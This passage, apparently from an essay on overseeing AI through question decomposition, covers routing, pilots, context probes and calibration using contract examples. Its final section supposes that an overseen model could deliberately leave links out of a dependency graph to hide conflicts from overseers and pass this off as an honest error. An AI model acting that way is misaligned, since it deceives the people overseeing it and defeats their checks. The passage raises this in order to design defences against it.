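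The router gets the five inputs from word counts, punctuation and keywords. For example, "compare" indicates deeper reasoning than "list". Questions above a threshold go to several agents, and a model then draws the dependency graph. Srivastava and colleagues report that routing improved performance by 3.6% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 7.9% for one with 32 billion.

These inputs can't distinguish the two contract questions. "Do any two contracts contradict each other?" and "Can the firm honour all 20 together?" each have seven words and one requirement. But the second can be much harder to split, depending on what the contracts say, and the score isn't based on their contents.

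### Running a pilot

An overseer with many similar questions can try several splits on a few of them. Xu, Zhu and colleagues tested this on their 128,000-token texts. They ran the split system at each chunk size on 3, 5 or 10 randomly chosen documents. They then used the best-scoring size for the full set and compared the result with that of the best size found by exhaustive search.

They did this with three models on two tasks, answering open questions and summarising, which gives six cases. With three documents per chunk size, the pilot matched the best score in one case and scored up to 8 points lower in the others. With five documents, it matched the best score in four cases. With ten, it matched in five and missed by one point in the sixth. A pilot therefore often needs only five documents, but usually more than three. The procedure draws a new sample for each chunk size, and some samples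 are easier than others, so using the same documents for every size might have made small pilots more reliable.

On both tasks, splitting generally helped and errors came mainly from long inputs. Xu, Zhu and colleagues didn't try the pilot on the masked-character task, where splitting hurt.

A pilot works for batches because the effort of running it is spread over many questions and the sampled questions resemble the rest. Even then, it can miss a rare kind of question. If 5% of a firm's contract bundles contain obligations that can't be separated, a random sample of ten bundles will include no such bundle about 60% of the time. For a single new question there is nothing to sample, so the overseer would have to run the split on the question itself, without an answer key to score the result.

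### A context probe

An overseer with only one question can still sample its subquestions. In a context probe, the same answerer responds to each sampled subquestion twice, once with only the context the split would provide and once with the whole context. The overseer counts how many answers change, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

Yuan and colleagues define dependence similarly. In their graphs, one step depends on an earlier step if removing the earlier one from the agent's context makes the agent's next action noticeably less valuable. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes a related comparison for whole tasks. One agent worked through a list of subtasks in a single context, and separate agents worked through the same list while passing on short messages. Because the subtasks were the same, any difference comes from what the agents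 can see.

Changed answers are not the same as lost accuracy. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* gave GPT-5.1 questions from MuSiQue, both whole and as isolated subquestions. The final answers differed for 40.3% of the questions, but accuracy fell by only 7.8 points, from 53.9% to 46.1%. A changed answer can go from right to wrong, from wrong to right, or from one wrong answer to another, so

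loss = share going from right to wrong − share going from wrong to right.

The loss therefore can't exceed the share of final answers that change. The overseer can measure that share without an answer key, though it may be far higher than the actual loss.

An overseer could probe the subquestions of contract question (b), whether any two contracts contradict each other, by sampling 40 of the 190 pairs. An answerer judges each sampled pair twice, first with only those two contracts and then with all 20. All the numbers in this example are invented.

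- Four answers change. In three cases, the two contracts seem to contradict each other, but a master agreement resolves the conflict. In the fourth, a definition in another contract creates a conflict that the pair alone doesn't show.
- As a control, the answerer judges the 40 pairs again from the two contracts alone, and one answer changes by chance.
- Scaled up to 190 pairs, the three cases correspond to about 14 false alarms. One is enough to give the wrong overall answer for a firm whose contracts are compatible, so a 10% change rate is far too high here.
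- The overseer adds the master agreement to every pair and repeats the probe. Now only one answer changes, no more than in the control.

From the probe, the overseer has learned that the split was missing something and what to add. But a clean result would be weak reassurance. If 12 of the 190 pairs depended on a third contract, a sample of 40 pairs would miss all 12 about 5% of the time. If only one pair did, the sample would miss it 79% of the time, and that pair could determine the answer.

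A probe of subanswers also can't detect a bad rule for combining them. In the steel example, any two contracts are compatible, so extra context changes no answer, yet the firm can't honour all 20. And the comparison assumes that the answerer reads the whole context well. If it makes mistakes on long texts, an answer may change because the version given with more context is wrong.

### Calibrating an estimate without known answers

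Predicting a loss of accuracy from a treewidth of 4 or a 10% change rate requires measuring how much accuracy was lost on other questions with similar values, which is possible only if their answers are known. The other methods also depend on known answers. Applying the rule that teams rarely help once a single agent scores above about 45% requires that agent's score, HM-ROUTER was trained on graded attempts, and Xu, Zhu and colleagues scored their pilots against reference answers. But overseers most want to use decomposition on questions whose answers nobody knows.

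One way around this is to calibrate on easier questions of the same form. For instance, lawyers could check bundles of five contracts completely, or insert contradictions into compatible contracts and count how many the answerers find. But the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of contracts. Five contracts form 10 pairs and 10 groups of three, while 20 contracts form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Suppose one group of three in 1,000 has a conflict that no pair reveals, independently of the other groups. Ten bundles of five would contain no such conflict about 90% of the time, but a single bundle of 20 would contain at least one about 68% of the time. Pairwise checks could therefore look safe on the test bundles and still miss a conflict in most bundles of 20.

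The answerers may change too. Across 18 comparisons with three models, Yu and colleagues found that using separate agents helped when their messages kept nearly everything the next agent needed, especially with weaker models. When messages lost information, the benefit shrank or reversed, especially with stronger models. They attribute this to stronger models gaining less from a shorter context and losing more when a useful detail is missing. A loss measured with an older model may therefore underestimate the loss with a newer, stronger one, even if the questions and the split are the same.

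*Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation* deals with database queries that have no reference answer. Its system, DecoVal, chooses the split whose pieces a given checker is expected to judge most reliably. This requires calibrating the checker instead of the question, which is easier if the pieces are of familiar kinds whose right answers people can establish. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, delegating a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. That would be safe, but it would exclude many of the questions amplification was meant to answer.

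### When the overseen model draws the graph

For a very hard question, the model being overseen may be the only one able to list the subquestions. It could hide a conflict between two contracts by leaving out the link between them. The question would then look easier to split, and no single answerer would see both contracts. In the audit, honest mistakes alone made 17 of 120 decompositions invalid, so an overseer who later finds a missing link may be unable to tell whether the omission was deliberate.

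A second model could draw its own graph, and the overseer could keep every link that appears in either. If each model missed 13% of links independently, the combined graph would miss only 1.7%. But similar models tend to make similar mistakes, and the second may be too weak to recognise a link the first missed.

The overseer could also check some of the pairs that the graph leaves unlinked. If the model reports 19 of the 20 links in the ring, 171 pairs are unlinked, and checking 17 of them at random has only about a 10% chance of finding the missing link. A 95% chance requires 163 checks, nearly as much work as checking every pair.

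Formal tasks offer better protection against faulty decompositions. DecoVal cuts queries by fixed rules, so the pieces provably recombine into the original query, whereas a language model might change the query's meaning without anyone noticing. *GNNVerifier* (2026) checks plans for using software tools against a graph of which tools' outputs fit which other tools' inputs, and its corrections reduced missing steps and wrong dependencies. Nobody has such a graph for contracts, so the overseer has to find the links by reading.
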